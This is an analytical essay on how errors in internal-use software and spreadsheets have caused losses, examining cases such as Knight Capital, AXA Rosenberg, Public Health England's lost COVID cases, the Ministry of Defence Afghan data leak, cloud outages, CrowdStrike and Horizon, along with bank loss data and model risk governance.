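Trading began at 9.30 a.m., and orders carrying the flag reached all eight servers. Seven handled them correctly, but the eighth sent out child orders continuously, with no count to stop it. While processing 212 parent orders from customers, it made over four million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 19,000 for each parent order. The trades covered 154 stocks and more than 397 million shares.

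The staff could see that something was wrong but not what. Suspecting the new code, they removed it from the seven servers where it worked. The flag then started Power Peg on those servers too, which sent out even more unwanted orders. Knight had no written plan for an incident like this. It had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. By the time the router stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. Unwinding these positions produced the loss, around $10 million for each minute of trading.

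The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy. Knight merged with a competitor the year after the loss. The $12 million penalty was very small compared with the loss, but SEC (2013) says this was its first case under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to an exchange.

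Knight's order router is a borderline case of an internal-use tool. The company built it for its own use, and customers saw only whether their orders went through. Some of the conditions that kept the analyst's workbook unreviewed also applied to the router: new code went into use without anyone's approval, and the program had direct access to the stock market. But unlike the workbook, the router was closer to the systems that deliver a product. Professional programmers wrote and maintained it, everyone at Knight knew it existed, customers depended on it every day, and a federal rule covered it. The case is good evidence that a small lapse in installing software can be ruinous, but it does little to show that tools are dangerous because they are internal.

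### AXA Rosenberg: an error found and kept quiet

AXA Rosenberg fits the definition better. The Californian company managed investors' money with a computer model that chose the shares for each client's portfolio. Clients bought the investment service and never used the model or saw its code. Co-founder Barr Rosenberg had developed the model, and an affiliated research company maintained it.

The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) traces the error to the connection between two parts of the model. One part, the risk model, estimated the risk of different shares, and another, the optimiser, weighed those risks against the expected returns to decide what to buy. In 2007 two programmers connected a new version of the risk model to the optimiser. Some of the risk figures arrived as decimals and others as percentages, and the code did not convert them to the same scale.

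Suppose, for example, that a portfolio has a risk of 5% from events at individual companies and 10% from common factors, such as an industry's fortunes, that move many shares together. If the first figure is entered as 5 and the second as 0.10, the optimiser will treat the larger risk as a fiftieth of the smaller one. It will then fill the portfolio with shares that are likely to fall at the same time. In AXA Rosenberg's case too, the optimiser gave common risks much less weight than its designers intended. The portfolios still looked normal. Clients might have had poor returns for a quarter or two, but that is common, and this was during the financial crisis.

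An employee discovered the error in June 2009, about two years after it entered the code. Rosenberg told the people who knew about it to keep quiet and not to fix it immediately. The company corrected the code that autumn without telling its clients. When some of them asked why their investments had done poorly, the company blamed market volatility. Rosenberg did not tell the SEC until March 2010, after learning that its examiners were coming, according to InvestmentNews' *Barr Rosenberg barred from securities biz for life*. Clients found out a month later.

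The error affected more than 600 client portfolios and cost them about $217 million (SEC, 2012). The company and its affiliates repaid that sum and shared a $25 million penalty, and the SEC barred Rosenberg from the industry for life. According to the order against him, SEC investigators found that the company had "concealed from investors a material error in its computer code".

Of these three cases, AXA Rosenberg's most clearly involved an error in an internal tool causing harm by itself. Its model chose the shares, and a scaling error changed those choices, whereas at JPMorgan people chose the positions and the model made them look safer. AXA Rosenberg's clients had hired the manager, but they could not inspect its code or decide whether it told them about mistakes. Outside finance, people can have even less choice about the tools that affect them.

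The concealment also shows a limit of better testing. Someone at AXA Rosenberg found the error, which reviewers often fail to do, but what happened next depended on people who stood to lose from admitting it. Clients could see only their returns, and the company controlled the explanation.

### The steps from error to loss

The three failures differ in almost every technical detail, but they went through much the same steps.

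| Step | JPMorgan | Knight Capital | AXA Rosenberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent error | A formula halves changes in rates | One server of eight keeps old code | Code mixes decimals and percentages |
| Decision that relies on it | Managers accept that risk is back within its limit | The router sends orders automatically | The company buys the shares that the optimiser selects |
| Growing exposure | $51 billion to $157 billion in three months | Over four million trades in 45 minutes | More than 600 portfolios over about two years |
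| Ignored warning | A $6.3 billion estimate and over 330 limit breaches | 97 emails before trading opened | Poor returns, then an employee's discovery |
| Late discovery | May 2012, after heavy losses | After the unwanted trades began | June 2009; clients learn in April 2010 |
| Loss | At least $6.2 billion | More than $460 million | About $217 million |

In all three cases *L*, the loss if nobody catches an error, kept rising until somebody stopped relying on the tool. Knight's staff knew within minutes that they had a problem, far sooner than anyone at AXA Rosenberg, but Knight still lost more than twice as much because its router could add millions of dollars of unwanted shares every second. The faster a tool can act, the sooner an organisation has to notice an error. A monthly check might be enough for a budget workbook, but even an hourly check would have been too slow for Knight's router.

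A quick check before use would probably have prevented the loss at Knight, where a second technician could have compared the eight servers in a few minutes. At AXA Rosenberg, a test portfolio with known risks should have exposed the difference in scale. Outside review was not enough at JPMorgan, where people outside the team examined the model, saw that it depended on error-prone manual work, and approved it. They lacked the time, and perhaps the standing, to make the Chief Investment Office fix the spreadsheets first.

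## How have internal tools harmed people outside the organisation?

AXA Rosenberg's clients had chosen the company whose code lost them money, but other people have suffered from failures in tools they had never heard of, at organisations they had never dealt with. "Internal" describes who uses a tool, and its failures can harm other people. Two failures at UK public bodies and two at cloud-computing companies are good examples, because official investigators or the organisations themselves have described them in detail.

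### Public Health England's missing cases

In autumn 2020, NHS Test and Trace, a government service, tried to reach everyone in England who tested positive for COVID-19. Its contact tracers asked each person who they had recently been close to, then told those contacts to stay at home. The tracers got their cases from Public Health England (PHE), the agency that collected results from the laboratories.

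The laboratories sent PHE plain text files. According to BBC News' *Excel* (2020), an automatic process copied these into Excel templates and loaded them into a central system. PHE's developers had built the templates in XLS, an old file format that holds only 65,536 rows, whereas the newer one holds about a million. Redgate's *Spreadsheet blamed for UK Covid-19 testing debacle* explains that each case took up many rows, so a file had room for only about 1,400 cases. When infections rose in September, some files reached the limit, and cases began to go missing between the laboratories and the tracers.

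Nobody at PHE noticed the problem for about a week. Health secretary Matt Hancock told Parliament in *Coronavirus update on testing and treatments* that 15,841 positive results had gone missing before staff discovered it on the night of Friday 2 October. The people who tested positive had all received their results on time, with instructions to isolate, but the tracers had not known to ask them for their contacts. Pulse's *Nearly 50k Covid contacts untraced amid PHE 'technical issue'* reported a Labour Party analysis that put the number of untraced contacts at up to 48,000.

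Tracers worked 6,500 extra hours that weekend and had reached 51% of the missing cases by Monday morning. Three weeks later, Harding (2020), the head of Test and Trace, wrote to MPs that tracers had eventually reached 79%. They had also notified 76% of the contacts those people named.

These contacts were third parties who had no say in PHE's choice of file format. Someone who had shared an office with an infected colleague might have visited an elderly relative in the days before a tracer rang.

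### How many people did the missing cases harm?

Economists saw the lapse as a rare chance to measure what contact tracing achieves. This is normally difficult because places with more tracing also differ in other ways that affect how the virus spreads. A fair test would delay tracing in areas chosen at random, which no government would do on purpose. PHE accidentally created something close to this test, known as a natural experiment, when some areas happened to lose many more cases than others.

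In *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, Fetzer and Graeber (2020) used public data on when each test was taken and when PHE first reported the result to estimate how many cases had reached the tracers late in each of 315 local areas of England. They then compared the later course of the epidemic in similar areas with many and few late cases. They attributed any extra rise in infections in the areas with many late cases to the lack of tracing, assuming that infections would otherwise have risen equally in both. They tested this assumption in several ways and found, for example, that the number of late cases in an area was unrelated to its population's make-up or to the earlier trend in its infections.

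Fetzer and Graeber estimated that the lapse in contact tracing led to between 126,836 and 185,188 extra infections and between 1,521 and 2,049 extra deaths. The lower death estimate would account for about 31% of all COVID-19 deaths in the weeks they studied. The journal version, *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (2021), reports that properly traced cases were associated with 63% fewer new infections and 66% fewer deaths over six weeks than cases the tracers had at first missed.

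Fetzer and Graeber warn against taking the totals at face value, partly because infections spread between areas and multiply. One extra infection leads to about 12 more over the next six rounds if each infected person infects 1.2 others on average, and about 17 more if each infects 1.3. So if the virus was already spreading slightly faster in the areas that lost the most cases, for some unrelated reason, the totals could include thousands of infections that the spreadsheet did not cause.

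Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, studied individual cases instead of comparing areas. They matched the missing results to tracing records and compared 15,285 delayed cases with 43,742 that were processed normally at about the same time. Tracers typically finished with the delayed cases six days after the test, compared with three days for the others.

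The delay put contacts of contacts most at risk, because a contact who doesn't know they have been exposed may go on to infect others. Outside the household, 7.9% of contacts of contacts caught the virus in the delayed group, compared with 5.9% in the comparison group. But most recorded contacts were within households, where isolation helps less, and across all contacts of contacts the rates were almost the same (5.8% and 5.7%). Hospital admissions were also similar (3.4% and 3.2%). Eight of these people died across the two groups, too few to show whether the delay caused any deaths.

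Findlater and colleagues could follow only named contacts, and only for a couple of steps along the chain of infection, so they could have missed other infections. Their comparison group had also waited three days for tracing, so they were comparing slow tracing with slower tracing. Many of the researchers worked for the UK Health Security Agency, which took over PHE's work and might prefer a small estimate. Fetzer and Graeber's method includes infections among unnamed contacts, such as strangers on a bus, but it depends on the areas being comparable.

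Fetzer and Graeber's totals are also hard to reconcile with official advisers' view of the tracing system. Shortly before the lapse, a report they endorsed concluded that tracing was having only "a marginal impact on transmission". If that was right, a three-day delay to less than a fifth of cases could hardly have caused a third of all deaths. A later review, *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, rates the overall evidence on contact tracing as inconclusive. The missing cases probably caused some extra infections, but the figure of 1,500 deaths is one contested estimate.

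### A hidden tab at the Ministry of Defence

A spreadsheet can also harm people when everything in it is correct. After the Taliban captured Kabul in August 2021, thousands of Afghans who had worked with British forces applied to move to the UK, and Ministry of Defence staff kept their details in a spreadsheet. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reports in *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025) that an official emailed the spreadsheet to a trusted contact outside the ministry on 22 February 2022. The ministry was in a hurry and needed outside help to confirm applicants' identities.

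The file had 33,345 lines of data on 18,700 applicants, including names, contact details and sometimes information about their families. The UK Defence Journal's *Afghan allies failed by years of delay and secrecy say MPs* reports that the official thought it covered only about 150 applicants. The rest of the data was in a hidden tab, according to BBC News' *MoD staff warned not to share hidden data before Afghan leak*. Hiding a tab in Excel doesn't delete it, and anyone who receives the file can usually make it reappear with a few clicks.

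As the BBC's headline suggests, staff had already been warned about hidden tabs. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Shifting heaven and earth?* (2026) nevertheless blamed the organisation more than the official. It called the leak "not simply an individual mistake but a foreseeable systemic failure" (quoted in Markson, 2026, *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find*). The committee also concluded that basic training could have prevented it. The earlier warnings don't contradict that conclusion, because a warning not to share hidden data does little for someone who doesn't know the data is there.

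The ministry also had earlier mistakes to learn from. In September 2021 its staff sent group emails that showed Afghan applicants one another's email addresses. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, later fined the ministry £350,000 for this. The unit handling the applications had 49 data breaches between 2021 and 2025.

The ministry learned of the leak on 14 August 2023, almost 18 months after the email, when details of ten applicants appeared on Facebook. Two journalists also contacted it. The ministry feared that publicity would lead the Taliban to the list, so it asked the High Court for an injunction. The court went further and on 1 September granted a super-injunction, which banned the press from reporting the leak or the existence of the order. The super-injunction remained in force until 15 July 2025.

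The order may have protected people, but it also kept outsiders from examining the failure. Ministers chose not to tell Parliament, and the Information Commissioner's Office decided it could not run its own investigation. Many applicants did not know about the leak either. The ministry tried to warn those in Pakistan within days of discovering it. It feared the news would spread if it contacted others, so it waited until just before the order ended to notify everyone else it could reach.

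It is unclear how much danger the leak added. Larisa Brown, a journalist who knew of the leak during the ban, told a committee of the UK Parliament that it had put potentially 100,000 people at risk. In a 2025 independent review for the ministry, Paul Rimmer thought it unlikely that the Taliban would target people merely for being on the list, and plausible that the list had not spread as far as officials had feared. But he assessed the general risk, and his review can't rule out harm to particular people.

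### What did the Afghan leak cost?

The ministry created a secret resettlement scheme, the Afghanistan Response Route, for people whom the leak had put at the highest risk and who did not qualify under other schemes. By July 2025 it had offered places to 1,531 applicants, and it estimated that 7,355 people would come to Britain, including family members. Another 3,185 applicants on the list qualified for other reasons. Most of the rest, 13,958 people whose details were in the same file, received no offer.

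The ministry estimated that the scheme would cost about £850 million, of which it thought the government had already spent £400 million. The National Audit Office would not vouch for these figures because the ministry had not given it enough evidence that they were complete and accurate. The ministry could not work out exactly what it had spent because its accounts mixed the scheme's costs with those of other Afghan resettlement work. It said it did this to comply with the super-injunction.

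The ministry also estimated a cost to the government of £128,000 per person. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Afghan resettlement schemes* (2026) found that this figure was based on actual costs for 2023–24, later forecasts, and the number of people the government expected to bring over from 2025–26 onwards. The figure left out earlier costs and everyone who had already arrived. By then the ministry had cut its estimate of the number of people eligible through the leak from 7,355 to 4,926, mainly because it had found that some qualified under another scheme.

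Resettling 4,926 people at £128,000 each would cost about £630 million. This reduces the share of the bill that the leak caused, but not the total, because the government will still pay to resettle the others. The £5.7 billion figure covers all the Afghan resettlement schemes since 2021, most of which had nothing to do with the spreadsheet. None of these estimates includes compensation for the people on the list.

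### Maintenance tools at Amazon and Google

Amazon and Google sell computing services that they test heavily, but their staff run those services with tools that customers never see. One such service is Amazon's S3, where other companies store the files behind their websites and apps. On 28 February 2017, staff at Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), were investigating why S3's billing system was slow. At 9.37 a.m. Pacific time, one of them ran a command to remove a few servers. The employee was following standard instructions but entered one of the command's inputs incorrectly, and the tool removed too many servers, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017).

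Some of those servers supported the index, which recorded the location of every file in that region, and others supported the system that allocated space for new files. Both systems needed a full restart, which took longer than staff expected. AWS had not fully restarted either system in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously in that time. S3 was back to normal at 1.54 p.m., more than four hours after the command.

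The outage affected people far beyond Amazon's direct customers. eWeek's *AWS's S3 Facility Hit by Outage, Many Services Disrupted* (2017) lists the messaging service Slack and the code-hosting site Bitbucket among the services that stopped working properly. For the first two hours, AWS couldn't update individual services on its status page because the software for doing so also depended on S3. Staff instead posted news on Twitter and in a banner on the page.

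AWS changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and blocks any removal that would leave a system with fewer than it needs. AWS also began checking its other maintenance tools for similar safeguards and sped up plans to divide S3 into smaller parts that staff could restart faster.

Google's mistake took much longer to have an effect. In early 2023, its staff used an internal tool to set up a private cloud (a group of servers reserved for one customer) for the Australian pension fund UniSuper. They left one setting blank. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that the system applied a default that nobody knew about, a one-year term with automatic deletion at the end. The private cloud worked normally until the term ran out, when the system deleted it.

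Google did not warn UniSuper before the deletion because it resulted from a choice Google's own staff had made, or failed to make, in an internal tool. If UniSuper or any other customer had requested the deletion, Google would have sent a warning first.

Google describes the incident as affecting one customer, UniSuper. But UniSuper managed the retirement savings of more than 620,000 people, who could not get into their accounts for over a week, according to CyberInsider's *Google Cloud shares details on incident impacting 620000 people*. UniSuper recovered because its backups, kept in a separate Google storage service, survived, but staff at both companies still worked around the clock for several days to rebuild the system.

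Google then checked all its other private clouds of this type for the same problem and corrected the default. It also lists retiring the internal tool among its remedies, but by its own account it did that in late 2023, months before the deletion. Like the unused code at Knight Capital, the blank setting could still do damage long after people stopped using the software it came from.

A later outage at AWS shows that such failures can happen without anyone making a mistake on the day. In October 2025 an automatic system wiped the network addresses that other computers used to find DynamoDB, an AWS database service. One program in the system drew up new versions of the address list, and three copies of a second program put them into use. Each copy first checked that its version was newer than the current one. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), one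 copy ran so slowly that its version was badly out of date by the time the copy applied it. The outdated version replaced a newer one, and another copy then deleted the outdated version in a routine clean-up, which left no addresses.

The database service was unreachable for almost three hours, and problems in other services lasted until the following afternoon. Staff had to repair the addresses by hand, and AWS switched off the automatic system worldwide until it could fix the fault. The safeguards AWS added in 2017 were meant to catch a bad instruction, but this instruction was good when the program checked it and went out of date before the program carried it out.

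### Could anyone undo the damage?

Whether the organisation could undo the harm once it found the mistake is a better measure of how serious these failures were than the number of people affected. Amazon's 2017 outage probably disrupted the work of more people than were on the leaked list of Afghans, but only for a few hours.

| Failure | Who was harmed | Time from mistake to discovery | Could anyone undo it? |
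|---|---|---|---|
| Public Health England, 2020 | Untraced contacts and the people they infected | About a week | Partly: tracers could make late calls but not reverse infections |
| Ministry of Defence, 2022 | Afghan applicants and their families | Almost 18 months | No: nobody can recall every copy of the list |
| Amazon, 2017 | S3's customers and their own users | Almost immediate | Yes, in just over four hours |
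| Google and UniSuper, 2024 | More than 620,000 pension fund members | About a year, when the deletion took effect | Yes, in over a week, using backups |

By this test the Afghan leak was the worst of the four, even if Rimmer was right that it added little danger for most of the people listed. The government could move some of them to Britain but could not make the list secret again. The PHE lapse may have caused more deaths than the leak, or none, and any deaths could not be undone either. Financial losses are easier to reverse, and AXA Rosenberg repaid its clients for theirs.

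Whether an organisation can undo a failure depends partly on what it has prepared. Without backups, the same blank setting might have permanently destroyed records that UniSuper needed. Finding an error early can also help, but only before it causes harm. UniSuper's setting had no effect for a year, and someone could easily have corrected it in that time, but the ministry lost control of the Afghan data as soon as the official sent the email.

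An organisation can reasonably rely on quick repairs for some mistakes, and AWS designs its systems expecting parts of them to fail. If a mistake cannot be undone, a repair protects only people who would be affected later, so the organisation has to check before anyone uses the tool or sends the file. That check can be worth far more to outsiders than to the organisation that would pay for it. Amazon's and Google's customers noticed the failures at once and could take their business elsewhere, but the Afghan applicants and PHE's untraced contacts had no other ministry or agency to turn to.

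## Are the losses unusually large, or do we hear only of the worst?

There is good evidence that internal tools often contain errors, fair evidence that they have contributed to many large losses, and very thin evidence that weaker scrutiny makes them cause more loss per tool than released products do. People often cite failures like those at JPMorgan and Public Health England as proof that internal tools are unusually dangerous, but that argument combines all three claims.

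The claim about errors is well supported for spreadsheets, at least for the large ones that auditors have inspected closely, but it is less certain for other internal tools.

### How people compile lists of disasters

Much of the evidence for large losses comes from collections of news stories, including a well-known one kept by the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group (EuSpRIG). Patrick O'Beirne, who has chaired the group, spent many years looking for public reports of spreadsheet errors. By September 2007 the collection had 89 stories going back to 1995, or about seven a year, according to the Society of Actuaries (2008). In one, a Canadian power company lost $24 million in 2003 because a cut-and-paste error led it to misprice a bid.

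An error gets onto such a list only if it does noticeable harm, somebody outside the organisation hears about it, a journalist mentions the spreadsheet in a story, and a volunteer finds the story. The group collects bad examples to warn people, which is a sensible reason. CFO magazine reported that the group gave its conference sessions titles like "Preventing Evil" to draw attention to lax oversight of spreadsheets. But nobody collects the spreadsheets that worked, or looks equally hard for failures of other software.

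Lists also simplify causes. An online *List of spreadsheet mistakes* gives the cause of a $6 billion loss involving a value-at-risk model as "Cut and paste issue", which leaves out the traders, their managers and the risk limits they ignored. The next entries have little in common with that loss, or with each other, except a spreadsheet. One is a research estimate that a fifth of papers with gene lists in Excel contained wrongly converted gene names, and the other is a typing mistake that turned a $100 refund from Crypto.com into a transfer of $10.47 million.

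The lists and the official inquiries support the claim that internal tools have contributed to many large losses, if "contributed" can mean anything from causing a loss to briefly hiding it. But we can't infer from them how risky a typical tool is.

### Ten disasters against none

Suppose there are a million internal tools and ten thousand released products, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a billion-dollar loss. We should expect ten disasters from the internal tools and 0.1 from the products. Someone who collected news stories would find about ten internal disasters and probably no product disasters. Yet each tool is as risky as each product, with an expected loss of $10,000.

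The list could mislead even if products were more dangerous. If there were a hundred internal tools for every product, and each product were ten times as likely to fail as each tool, we should still expect ten internal disasters for every product disaster. Nobody knows the real ratio, but internal tools must far outnumber products. The one institution that Thorne and Hancock scanned had more than 200 spreadsheets per member of staff.

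Secrecy has the opposite effect. Customers usually notice when a product fails, whereas an organisation can often keep an internal failure quiet, as AXA Rosenberg did for months. If outsiders hear of every product disaster but only one internal disaster in five, they will hear of only two of the ten internal disasters in the example. A list of known failures could therefore make internal tools look either more or less dangerous than they are, and we can't tell which from the number of failures on it.

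### A few losses make up much of the total

The size of the losses on these lists is also less informative than it looks. Banks keep unusually full records of operational losses, which come from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events, and include fraud and lawsuits as well as software errors. These losses are heavy-tailed, meaning most are small but a few are so large that they make up much of the total.

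The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, reported on 10.6 million losses at 119 banks in its *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009). The losses came to €59.6 billion. Only 1.6% of them were €20,000 or more, but these accounted for 90% of the total amount. The 20 largest alone came to €17.6 billion, or 29.5%. The average loss was about €5,600, and without those 20 it would have been about €4,000. By comparison, leaving out the 20 tallest of ten million people would hardly change their average height.

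Statisticians often describe such losses with a Pareto distribution. In its simplest form, the chance that a loss is larger than *x* is

(*m* / *x*)^*k*,

where *m* is the smallest loss counted and *k* determines how quickly large losses become rare. If *k* is 1, losses ten times as large are a tenth as common. For every 1,000 losses above €1 million, there would be about 100 above €10 million, ten above €100 million and one above €1 billion. The nine losses between €100 million and €1 billion would cost about as much altogether as the 900 between €1 million and €10 million.

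More recent data have the same pattern. The *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026) draws on a database of 1,292,110 events and €674 billion in losses, built from anonymised records that financial firms share through their association, ORX. In 2021 the ten largest events cost €5.9 billion, or 29% of that year's total, according to Financial IT. The average event cost €236,717, so there must have been about 86,000 events that year. Over six years, the top ten's share ranged from 20% to 40%.

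Heavy tails make risk hard to estimate even with a lot of data. *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) used more than 700,000 ORX events from 74 large banks to estimate how much the banks could lose in a year so bad that it is expected only once in a thousand years. One common method gave about €57 billion and another about €117 billion. There are only dozens or hundreds of news stories about internal tools, so one or two of them can determine the estimate. JPMorgan's loss, for example, was about 90% of the combined losses of JPMorgan, Knight Capital and AXA Rosenberg.

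A list of the worst failures of internal tools would look alarming even if these tools were no more dangerous than anything else a bank uses, just as a list of the worst frauds or lawsuits would.

### Do banks record which tool failed?

The standard records of bank losses don't identify the tool involved, so banks can't use them to compare losses that involved internal tools with the rest. The Accord Implementation Group's *2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise*, for example, asked banks to fill in 15 columns for each loss. These covered its dates, size, country and insurance, the part of the business affected and the type of event, but not the software or spreadsheet involved.

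The event types are a poor substitute, because a bank could file a spreadsheet mistake under several of them. "Business disruption and system failures" made up less than 2% of the money lost in the Basel Committee's data, but that figure may leave out losses caused by faulty software. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, which contains the current rules, lists "model errors" as an example of a flawed product, and puts data entry errors, accounting errors and "model / system misoperation" under failures to carry out transactions properly. Banks must also describe the causes of each loss in words. A bank could search its own descriptions for spreadsheets, but it is hard to total losses across dozens of banks from free text.

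ORX's *Setting the standards for reporting operational risk losses across the financial sector* (2025) describes finer categories, including products, processes, causes and risk themes, but the analysis ORX advertises is by business line and event type.

The *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), which the European Commission adopted in May, will soon require European banks to flag losses that involve models, computer systems or outside suppliers. It also separates errors in a model's design from errors in putting a sound model into practice. JPMorgan's faulty formula would probably be the second kind, since the modeller had intended the right calculation. There is still no flag for spreadsheets or for tools that staff built themselves. But a loss with the computer flag and not the supplier flag would probably involve a system that the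 bank ran itself, so researchers could roughly compare these losses with others.

But even a perfect record of losses would not show how risky a type of tool is without a count of how many were in use. Solutions Magazine's *Of the 3,383 incidents recorded in 2025, cybersecurity accounted for only 10%* reports that nearly a third of major incidents in the financial sector began with a third party, such as an IT supplier or another bank. That share doesn't show whether supplied systems are riskier than internal ones, because it doesn't account for how many of each the firms were using.

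### CrowdStrike: a product failure on millions of computers

Some released products have failed as badly as any internal tool. On 19 July 2024, the US security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its software that runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of an attack. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly, which is close to what JPMorgan's traders lost.

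CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch in a new type of detection rule, which CrowdStrike added to Falcon in February. The definition of these rules listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. Testers missed the difference because every rule they tried had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st place, so Falcon never needed the missing value. The first few rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers also had wildcards there. The July update included a rule that required a particular value there, so Falcon tried to read a 21st input that did not exist, and the computer crashed.

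CrowdStrike had run automated tests and a stress test on the new type of rule, and it put every new version of Falcon through Microsoft's certification programme. But it treated new rules as data rather than code, and sent them out without trying them on a small group of customers first. If it had started with 1% of the affected computers, it might have crashed 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since introduced gradual releases and let customers choose when to install new rules.

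CrowdStrike's last check before release was a program that validated new rules. It approved the faulty one because it, too, assumed there would be 21 inputs. Customers never used this program, so an internal-use tool helped cause one of the most expensive product failures on record. That makes it hard to classify the loss as either an internal-tool loss or a product loss.

### Horizon: faulty accounts and wrongful convictions

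The Post Office's Horizon system did much worse harm to individuals. Fujitsu supplied the software, and from 1999 sub-postmasters, who ran local post offices in the UK, had to use it for their accounts. Errors in Horizon could make money appear to be missing. The Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters repay the supposed shortfalls, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. Some went to prison, and many lost their homes or businesses. In 2019 a High Court judge ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions.

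Unlike an analyst's workbook, Horizon was not obscure. Fujitsu, a professional supplier, built it under a large government contract, the Post Office tested it before accepting it, and teams at both organisations maintained it for decades. Although Horizon was a product for Fujitsu, it was an internal-use tool for the Post Office.

CrowdStrike and Horizon show that professional development and formal testing don't reliably prevent disasters, but two hand-picked famous failures can't establish that products are more dangerous than internal tools. A list of product disasters would have the same bias as a list of spreadsheet disasters.

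Better testing might not lead to smaller losses per item. It lowers the chance of failure, but a successful product can fail for millions of customers at once. If a product is a tenth as likely to fail as an internal tool but its failures cost 100 times as much, its expected loss is ten times as large. Weaker scrutiny could therefore make internal tools more dangerous than they need to be, even if they cause less loss on average than products do.

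### How much of a loss should count against the tool?

Few large losses can be attributed to a tool as clearly as AXA Rosenberg's. Horizon's bugs created false shortfalls, but these led to prosecutions because the Post Office insisted that the system was reliable. If its managers had believed the sub-postmasters, the same bugs might have caused little more than arguments about money.

Because losses are heavy-tailed, how we divide the blame for the largest ones can matter more than everything else in the data. If all of JPMorgan's loss counts against its spreadsheets, the tools at JPMorgan, Knight Capital and AXA Rosenberg caused about $6.9 billion of losses. If only a tenth counts, the total falls to about $1.3 billion, and nobody has a reliable way to choose between these figures.

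Research on banks points to causes beyond faulty tools. Aldasoro and colleagues cite a study of US financial firms by Chernobai and colleagues (2011), who traced most operational losses to a breakdown of internal controls. Firms with these losses also tended to be more complex and to pay their chief executives more in share options and bonuses. In their own data, Aldasoro and colleagues found that operational losses rose after credit booms, when banks lend and take risks more freely. A tool may be more likely to contribute to a large loss during a boom because people are using it to justify larger bets. These findings don't rule out tools as a cause, since a missing check on a spreadsheet is itself a breakdown of internal controls.

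### What would settle the comparison?

To find out whether weaker scrutiny makes internal tools cause more loss per tool, researchers would first need to count the tools, including those that never caused trouble. Few organisations could supply that count. *Eight of the Worst Spreadsheet Blunders* quotes EuSpRIG's complaint about a "widespread failure to inventory" important spreadsheets. Researchers would also need the losses from each tool, a consistent rule for how much of each loss to attribute to the tool, and the same data for products that do similar work.

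Even then, internal tools and products would differ in many ways besides scrutiny. A better test would compare losses from the same tools before and after an organisation added controls. Aldasoro and colleagues found lower losses where bank regulation and supervision were stronger, which fits the idea that scrutiny helps. But they compared regions of the world, which differ in many other ways, and most of the losses in their data, by value, came from improper business practices rather than faulty tools.

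A before-and-after comparison could mislead as well. ORX's *Gross op risk losses fall despite geopolitical and regulatory uncertainty* reports that member banks lost €13.8 billion in one year, compared with an average of €23.8 billion a year over the previous five. A bank that introduced spreadsheet controls that year might have credited them with an industry-wide fall in losses. It would do better to introduce the controls in a few randomly chosen departments first and compare those departments' losses with the rest.

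Disasters are too rare for such a trial to measure directly. If controls halved a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, then even with a million tools in each group, we should expect about ten disasters without the controls and five with them, a gap that could easily arise by chance. Researchers would learn more from serious errors and near misses, such as a wrong price that somebody corrects just before the bank trades on it, because these happen often enough to compare.

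## How do banks govern internal models, and has it worked?

Banks have the most developed system for reviewing tools according to what depends on them, called model risk management. Since 2011, US regulators have asked banks to list, test and monitor the models they rely on, whether or not customers see them. A valuation model used only on the trading floor can therefore get a much stricter review than a savings calculator on the bank's public website.

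*Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known as SR 11-7, set the pattern for how banks govern internal models. The Federal Reserve issued it in April 2011 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis, before which banks had trusted models that underestimated how many investments could lose value at the same time.

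### What regulators asked for in 2011

The 2011 guidance defined a model as any method that uses mathematical, statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. The definition didn't depend on the software, so a spreadsheet could be a model.

Banks were to keep an inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired. They were to apply the most rigorous checks to models that materially affected their decisions or finances. People who had neither built nor used a model, and who had no stake in the outcome, would normally validate it by testing whether it worked as intended. The bank would then monitor the model and review it at least once a year.

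The guiding principle was effective challenge, meaning critical review by people who can get a model changed. The Federal Reserve wrote that this depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". A reviewer has to want to find problems, know enough to recognise them, and have enough standing to make the builder fix them.

These requirements address several of the conditions that left the analyst's workbook unchecked. Managers can use the inventory to see which models exist, and validation gives someone other than the builder a chance to object. Bank examiners can also review models that customers never see. But the guidance focused mainly on whether a model's estimates were sound, and less on what a tool could access or do.

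### One spreadsheet goes through the process

Suppose an analyst at a large bank builds a spreadsheet to estimate next year's losses on $2 billion of loans to small businesses. It calculates

expected loss = amount lent × share that defaults × share of defaulted lending not recovered.

If 3% of the lending defaults and the bank fails to recover 40% of that, it will lose $24 million. The analyst estimated the 3% from a statistical relationship between unemployment and past defaults, which makes the spreadsheet a model rather than simple arithmetic.

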